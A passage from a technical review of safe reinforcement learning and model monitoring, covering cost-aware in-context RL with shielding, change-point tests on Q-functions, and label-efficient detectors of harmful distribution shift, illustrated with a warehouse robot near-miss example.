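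The recorded state in this benchmark includes the mug's orientation, so a cost model that took the next state as input could calculate the tilt almost exactly. Its residuals would stay near zero while the total cost rose. Because the cost rule never changes, the benchmark would be useful for measuring a cost detector's false alarms, but it cannot measure missed changes. Coursey and colleagues leave open how errors in detecting task changes would affect methods such as EWC, which require a signal for when to store the important weights.

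### Encoders that receive costs

Some recent methods do include costs in the agent's context. In-context reinforcement learning trains a network on many tasks and then fixes its weights. The agent adapts to a new task by taking its growing history as input. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add the cost of each step to this history. Their method, SCARED, trains the policy to maximise

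$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k R_k\Big] - \lambda \sum_k \max(0,\, J_k - d),$$

where $R_k$ is the total reward in episode $k$, $J_k$ is its expected cost, and $d$ is the cost limit. Training adjusts the penalty $\lambda$ according to the worst episode. Like positive violation, the formula counts only costs above the limit.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds a shield to SCARED. The shield predicts the future cost of each candidate action and compares it with the budget left in the episode. If the prediction exceeds the budget by $x$, the shield multiplies the action's weight by $e^{-x}$. With a remaining budget of 2 and a predicted cost of 5, the factor is about 0.05. The paper's problem statement is less strict than SCARED's because it limits only the average cost over all episodes.

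Three of the five tests by Kwon and colleagues require the agent to find hazards it cannot see. Most goals and obstacles are near the centre in training and closer to the edges in testing. In a simple room, the shield reduced the average cost from 1.66 to 0.87 over 100 test tasks and raised the average reward from 0.62 to 0.90. With two simulated vehicles, the shielded agent had higher costs than SCARED at first, but lower costs from the second or third episode. On Half-Cheetah, the shield cut costs by 81% but also cut reward by 39%. Kwon and colleagues link this caution to the model's larger prediction errors on that task.

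An encoder can therefore use costs to infer an unfamiliar arrangement of hazards. These tests do not show that it can detect a change, because each environment stays fixed while the agent adapts to it. The goals and obstacles are also both in new positions, so reward and cost both differ from training. The running tests vary a target speed between tasks. If this acts as a speed limit, the tasks may differ only in cost, but the target stays fixed during each test.

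Training on fixed environments may make later changes harder to handle, because old evidence never becomes outdated and the agent isn't trained to discount it. If an obstacle moved after 20 episodes, the history would contain 20 episodes of evidence that its new position was safe. Experimenters could test this by moving the obstacles partway through a run while leaving the goal in place.

### A separate factor for cost

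Feng, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Factored Adaptation for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, use separate latent factors for changes in dynamics and changes in reward. A safety version could add a third factor for cost:

$$p(s',r,c \mid s,a,z) = p(s' \mid s,a,z_p)\; p(r \mid s,a,z_r)\; p(c \mid s,a,s',z_c).$$

The factors $z_p$, $z_r$ and $z_c$ represent dynamics, reward and cost. A shift in $z_c$ alone would suggest that the cost rule, or something missing from the recorded state, had changed. Including the next state $s'$ in the cost model prevents a change in dynamics, such as a slippery floor, from looking like a change in the cost rule, such as a new definition of a near miss.

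Separate factors in the formula may still encode the same change. If the second crew and the blocked aisle always appeared together in training, $z_c$ could encode the blocked aisle instead of the second crew, so the training data would need examples of each without the other. The encoder for $z_c$ would also need to receive costs, with a model suited to binary costs that are rarely 1. Otherwise, the model could learn to predict zero cost almost everywhere and still have a small average error.

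The encoder would also need a long enough history. If risks of 0.03 and 0.117 are equally likely at first and the true risk is 0.117, reaching odds of 100 to 1 in its favor takes about 60 steps in the bay, or 600 steps of the robot's work under the 10% cap. A short window may be enough to identify a change in dynamics, which affects every movement, but such a window will often contain no near misses. A longer window holds more evidence but, after a change, mixes data from the old and new conditions.

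None of the experiments above changes only the cost function while the agent is running, so they don't measure the rate of false alarms or missed changes for a cost factor. An uncertain estimate may still justify tightening the cap, but before relaxing it, the managers should also require a test with a known error rate, such as the reversed bet.

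## Evidence from recorded data

In a simulation, the experimenter knows when the change happened, and so can count false alarms and measure detection delays. Recorded data rarely include the time of the change. Some researchers analyse the data unaltered, without knowing which alarms were correct. Others insert an artificial change into real data, which tells them when the change happened but makes the test less realistic.

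### A test on medical interns

The stationarity test of Li and colleagues, which the *Annals of Statistics* published in 2025, works on a finished record. It examines the optimal Q-function $Q(s,a)$, the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. The best policy picks the action with the highest $Q$ in each state, so an agent can safely train on old data if $Q$ has stayed the same. The test works as follows:

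1. Take the last $\kappa$ time steps of the record. Consider every possible change point among them, except those close to either end.
2. For each one, estimate $Q$ separately from the data before and after it. Average the absolute gap between the two estimates over the recorded states and actions. (Two other versions use the largest gap.)
3. Give less weight to change points near the ends, where one estimate has little data, and keep the largest weighted gap.
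4. Use a bootstrap to estimate how large this gap would be by chance if $Q$ had not changed.
5. Increase $\kappa$ until the test first reports a change. The start of the previous window, the longest that passed, is the estimated time of the most recent change.

In simulations with abrupt and gradual changes to either the reward or the dynamics, the test kept false positives at its 5% target. Gradual changes were harder to detect.

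The test performed less well in a simulation designed to resemble a real health study. The dynamics changed at step 25 of 50, and the test too often reported a change within the last 25 steps, where there was none. Most estimates of the change point were near step 30. Li and colleagues explain that the simulated people's states took about five steps to settle after the change. A temporary shift in the visit distribution was therefore enough to cause false alarms. This is a concern for any agent whose visits shift as it learns.

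The real data came from the 2018 Intern Health Study, which followed doctors in their first year of training in the United States. Each week, each intern had a 1/4 chance of receiving app messages encouraging physical activity. The reward was the intern's average daily step count, and the state included sleep, mood and recent steps. Li and colleagues looked for changes in the first 22 weeks and used the last four to estimate how well different policies would have done. The table gives the estimated daily steps with a discount factor of 0.9.

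| Specialty | Interns | Most recent change | Policy trained on data since the change | Policy trained on all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency medicine | 141 | Week 16 | 8,237 | 8,108 |
| Paediatrics | 211 | Week 17 | 7,883 | 7,925 |
| Family practice | 125 | None found | 8,063 | 8,063 |

Nobody knows whether the interns' responses changed in those weeks, so the study can't provide a false-alarm rate. The estimated gain of 129 steps in emergency medicine suggests that the alarm there was useful, although nobody put the policy into practice. In paediatrics, the results suggested two changes, with conditions after the second much like those before the first. Discarding the older data then made the policy slightly worse. The same could happen in the warehouse if a crew left the loading bay and later returned, because the old near-miss records would become relevant again.

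### A Q-function for cost

The test cannot tell whether the reward or the dynamics changed, because the optimal Q-function combines them:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a') .$$

Li and colleagues leave separate tests of the two components to future research.

To apply the test to safety, the managers could replace the reward with the cost and the maximum with a minimum. $Q$ would then be the lowest future cost the robot can achieve after a given action. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the robot can leave the bay after one step. Staying on the open floor for good has a discounted cost of $0.001/0.1 = 0.01$, so a step in the bay has a value of

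$$0.03 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.039 .$$

If a second crew raises the bay's risk to 0.117, the value becomes 0.126. If boxes block the exit and keep the robot in an unchanged bay for five steps instead of one, the value becomes 0.129. The test would respond almost identically to both events.

An alarm from this test would still be useful, because no policy can comply if the lowest achievable cost rises above the limit. But the alarm wouldn't show whether the robot's current policy exceeds the limit, since the calculation assumes the robot avoids danger from the next step onwards.

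Setting the discount factor to zero removes the second term, so $Q$ becomes the cost function $c(s,a)$ and the blocked exit has no effect. Because the test averages absolute gaps, a rise in risk on the floor also can't cancel a fall in the bay. This looks like the better version for deciding whether the cost has changed, although unrecorded variables such as lorries could still make its result wrong. It would also need much more data than the intern study, because most of the robot's steps have a cost of zero, whereas every week of the intern study produced an informative step count.

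### Monitoring prediction models

More evidence comes from monitors of deployed prediction models, such as image classifiers. The model's errors correspond to the safety cost, and the monitor raises an alarm when the average error is too high. Someone has to supply the correct answer, or label, before the monitor can check a prediction.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a monitor on two collections of images that they had altered. The monitor was meant to raise an alarm only if a classifier's error rate rose by more than 10 percentage points. They trained a classifier on clean handwritten digits, then gave it clean or distorted digits in batches of 50. Over 50 runs of each kind, clean digits produced no sign of deterioration. Shifting the digits was the only distortion that consistently did enough harm to trigger an alarm, though it looks the mildest to a person. In photographs with artificial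 fog, only the thickest of three fog levels did so. As intended, the monitor did not respond to real changes that did little harm.

Timans and colleagues studied a change that occurred naturally in recorded data. A model learned to classify land use from 11 years of satellite images and then classified images from the next five years. For each image it gave a set of possible answers, and the monitor tested whether the right answer was missing from the set more than 10% of the time, with a false-alarm probability of at most 10%. The error rate fell slightly in the second year before rising steeply. Over 50 runs, the betting test had the shortest detection delays of the monitors with a false-alarm guarantee. A simple running average followed the true error rate well but raised false alarms. The results were similar on data from a simulated naval gas turbine whose compressor gradually wore out.

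These monitors need labels. Timans and colleagues assume each label arrives immediately after the prediction, while Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow labels to arrive later in batches. Labels for safety costs are often delayed in this way, for example when a supervisor has to confirm near misses from video.

### Monitoring without labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that needs no labels during operation. A second model predicts the deployed model's errors, and the monitor flags cases where the predicted error is large. They use labelled data from before deployment to set the threshold for a flag, so that at most 20% of flagged cases had small errors. The monitor raises an alarm when the proportion of flagged cases rises too far.

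The monitor was tested on records of house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health, with 7,273 planted changes. It detected 83% of harmful changes on average, and 11% of its alarms were false. Directly averaging the predicted errors detected only 67%, and 41% of those alarms were false. The second model predicted the size of each error poorly, but it could still pick out many of the large ones.

A test on US census data used natural differences between states and years. Models trained in one state on 2014 data predicted incomes in other states from 2014 to 2018. The monitor's alarms were rarely false (1.9%), but it missed 52% of harmful changes. Researchers introduced the new data at observation 3,300, and the monitor detected changes at observation 3,727 on average, about 430 observations later.

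The guarantee assumes that flagged cases with small errors become no more common than they were before deployment. This is hard to check without labels, and it could easily be false in the warehouse. If the crew leaves the bay and the robot starts going there more often, the monitor will flag more steps even though each one has become safer.

Like a context encoder that receives no costs, the method can miss a change in the cost function. Its alarm depends only on the model's inputs, so it would not respond if the bay became more dangerous while the robot drove exactly as before.

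The calibration would also fail because costs are rare. Even when the bay's risk is 0.117, 88% of the steps there are safe. No threshold based on location could keep false flags below 20%, because that would require a place where more than four steps in five produced a near miss.

### Combining a few labels with predictions

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. A second model supplies provisional labels for all 16, and the true label corrects its bias. The estimated error rate at each step is

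$$\hat R = \frac{\eta}{15}\sum_{j=1}^{15} \tilde\ell_j + \big(\ell - \eta\,\tilde\ell\,\big).$$

Here $\tilde\ell_j$ are the errors computed from the provisional labels on the unlabelled cases, $\ell$ and $\tilde\ell$ are the true and provisional errors on the labelled case, and $\eta$ controls how much the estimate relies on the second model. The provisional terms cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the second model is. A good second model reduces the random variation in the estimate.

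The experiments used images with gradually increasing noise and a language model that received harder questions from step 200. The table gives the approximate step of each event.

| Task | True error rate passes the limit | Alarm with labels and predictions | Alarm with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 600 | 760 | 800 |
| Harder questions | 280 | 500 | 530 |

The predictions shortened the delay by 20% in the first task and 12% in the second. A monitor without labels never raised an alarm on the noisy images. In separate runs of the question task without a harmful change, the false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target. Stronger second models led to earlier alarms, at about step 450 with the best of five and step 509 with the weakest.

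In the warehouse, software could scan all the video for near misses while a supervisor checked a random one-sixteenth of the clips. Suppose the bay's risk is 0.117 against a limit of 0.05, and the software catches 80% of near misses and wrongly flags 1% of safe steps. The value of $\eta$ that minimises the variance reduces it by about two-thirds. But the estimate can now lie well below 0 or above 1, and the test has to allow for this wider range, so the alarm would come only about 5% sooner according to Zhang and colleagues' approximate formula. A smaller $\eta$ of 0.5 would improve this to about 14%. Both gains are modest, and having the supervisor check more clips might well help more.

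The order in which outcomes arrive matters too. People may report a near miss at once but take days to confirm that the other steps were safe. In 200 steps at the bay's normal risk of 0.03, the managers should expect six near misses. If they processed all six before the safe steps, the bet of 1.41 from the earlier example would multiply their wealth by 164 and cause a false alarm. They should therefore process outcomes in the order the steps happened and wait for missing confirmations, even though waiting delays any alarm.

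### From predictors to agents

A robot's actions determine which costs it observes next, whereas an image classifier doesn't usually choose its next image. A monitor that works well on a classifier's recorded predictions may therefore fail on a reinforcement learning agent.

All four monitors test whether the average error is too high, so the results above provide evidence about testing a cost limit but little about detecting a changed cost function. Also, a classifier keeps receiving images after an alarm, whereas closing the bay stops new evidence from arriving and can make later changes dormant.

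The guarantees for three of the monitors also assume independent observations. Timans and colleagues don't require independence, so their test suits a sequence of robot steps better. The tolerance needs adjusting too, because the five percentage points that Podkopaev and Ramdas allowed for the foggy photographs would let the bay's risk rise from 0.03 to 0.08 without an alarm. Their version for relative increases would suit the bay better.

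Agents that are still learning can trigger many alarms. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran detectors on simulated teams during training. One detector reacted early to a change but raised roughly 300 alarms before and after it. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), which simulates 30 days of monitoring, warns that engineers start to ignore or disable monitors that raise too many alarms. Twenty daily tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, would produce about 30 false alarms in that time. In the simulations, the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms but often made the monitors miss real changes.

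### Robots and vehicles

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) studies a setting closer to a working agent. Its monitor predicts whether a robot's current attempt at a task will fail, and keeps learning from the outcomes. The target false-alarm rate was 10% of successful attempts. In the first 20 attempts after a change, the actual rate was between 9.9% and 11.7% across five groups of benchmark tasks, and the monitor caught 79% to 95% of failures. A monitor that had stopped learning had similar false-alarm rates but caught only 44% to 92% of failures, so a stable false-alarm rate does not show that a monitor still detects failures well.

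On real robots, the two monitors performed equally well just after an unannounced switch, and the learning monitor performed better as outcomes came in. Because every attempt ends in success or failure, the learning monitor receives useful feedback far more often than a monitor of near misses would.

Unfamiliar conditions are not necessarily dangerous. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) changed the gravity and the pole in a simulated pole-balancing task. In many settings, the system moved very differently than it had in training but stayed well within its safety limits. They therefore predict violations of the safety rule directly, with case studies on a small F1Tenth car and a race car. Their method assumes that the rule never changes, so it suits a collision limit but couldn't detect a change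 in what counts as a near miss.

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) tracks observation and reward errors separately, as Domberg and Schildbach do. It does this because reward errors may be sparse or late, and observation errors don't show how a change affects the task. But it reports a change when either error becomes abnormal, and it has no separate test for cost.

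None of these experiments measures how well a detector finds a change in safety cost alone, but the warehouse managers could test this with the robot's log. As long as the robot's policy doesn't react, a change in the cost function alters only the recorded costs. To simulate a rise in the bay's risk from 0.03 to 0.117, the managers could relabel each safe step there as a near miss with probability 0.09, starting from a chosen date. They could measure the detector's delay by running it on many altered copies of the log. They could also run it on unaltered data from periods when the crew and its work were known to be stable, to measure how often it raises false alarms, including when a blocked aisle changes the robot's route.

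The planted near misses would be less clustered than real ones unless the managers also imitated the effect of lorries. The log also couldn't show how a robot that was still learning would respond to the extra near misses, so the managers would need a simulator or a supervised trial to find out.
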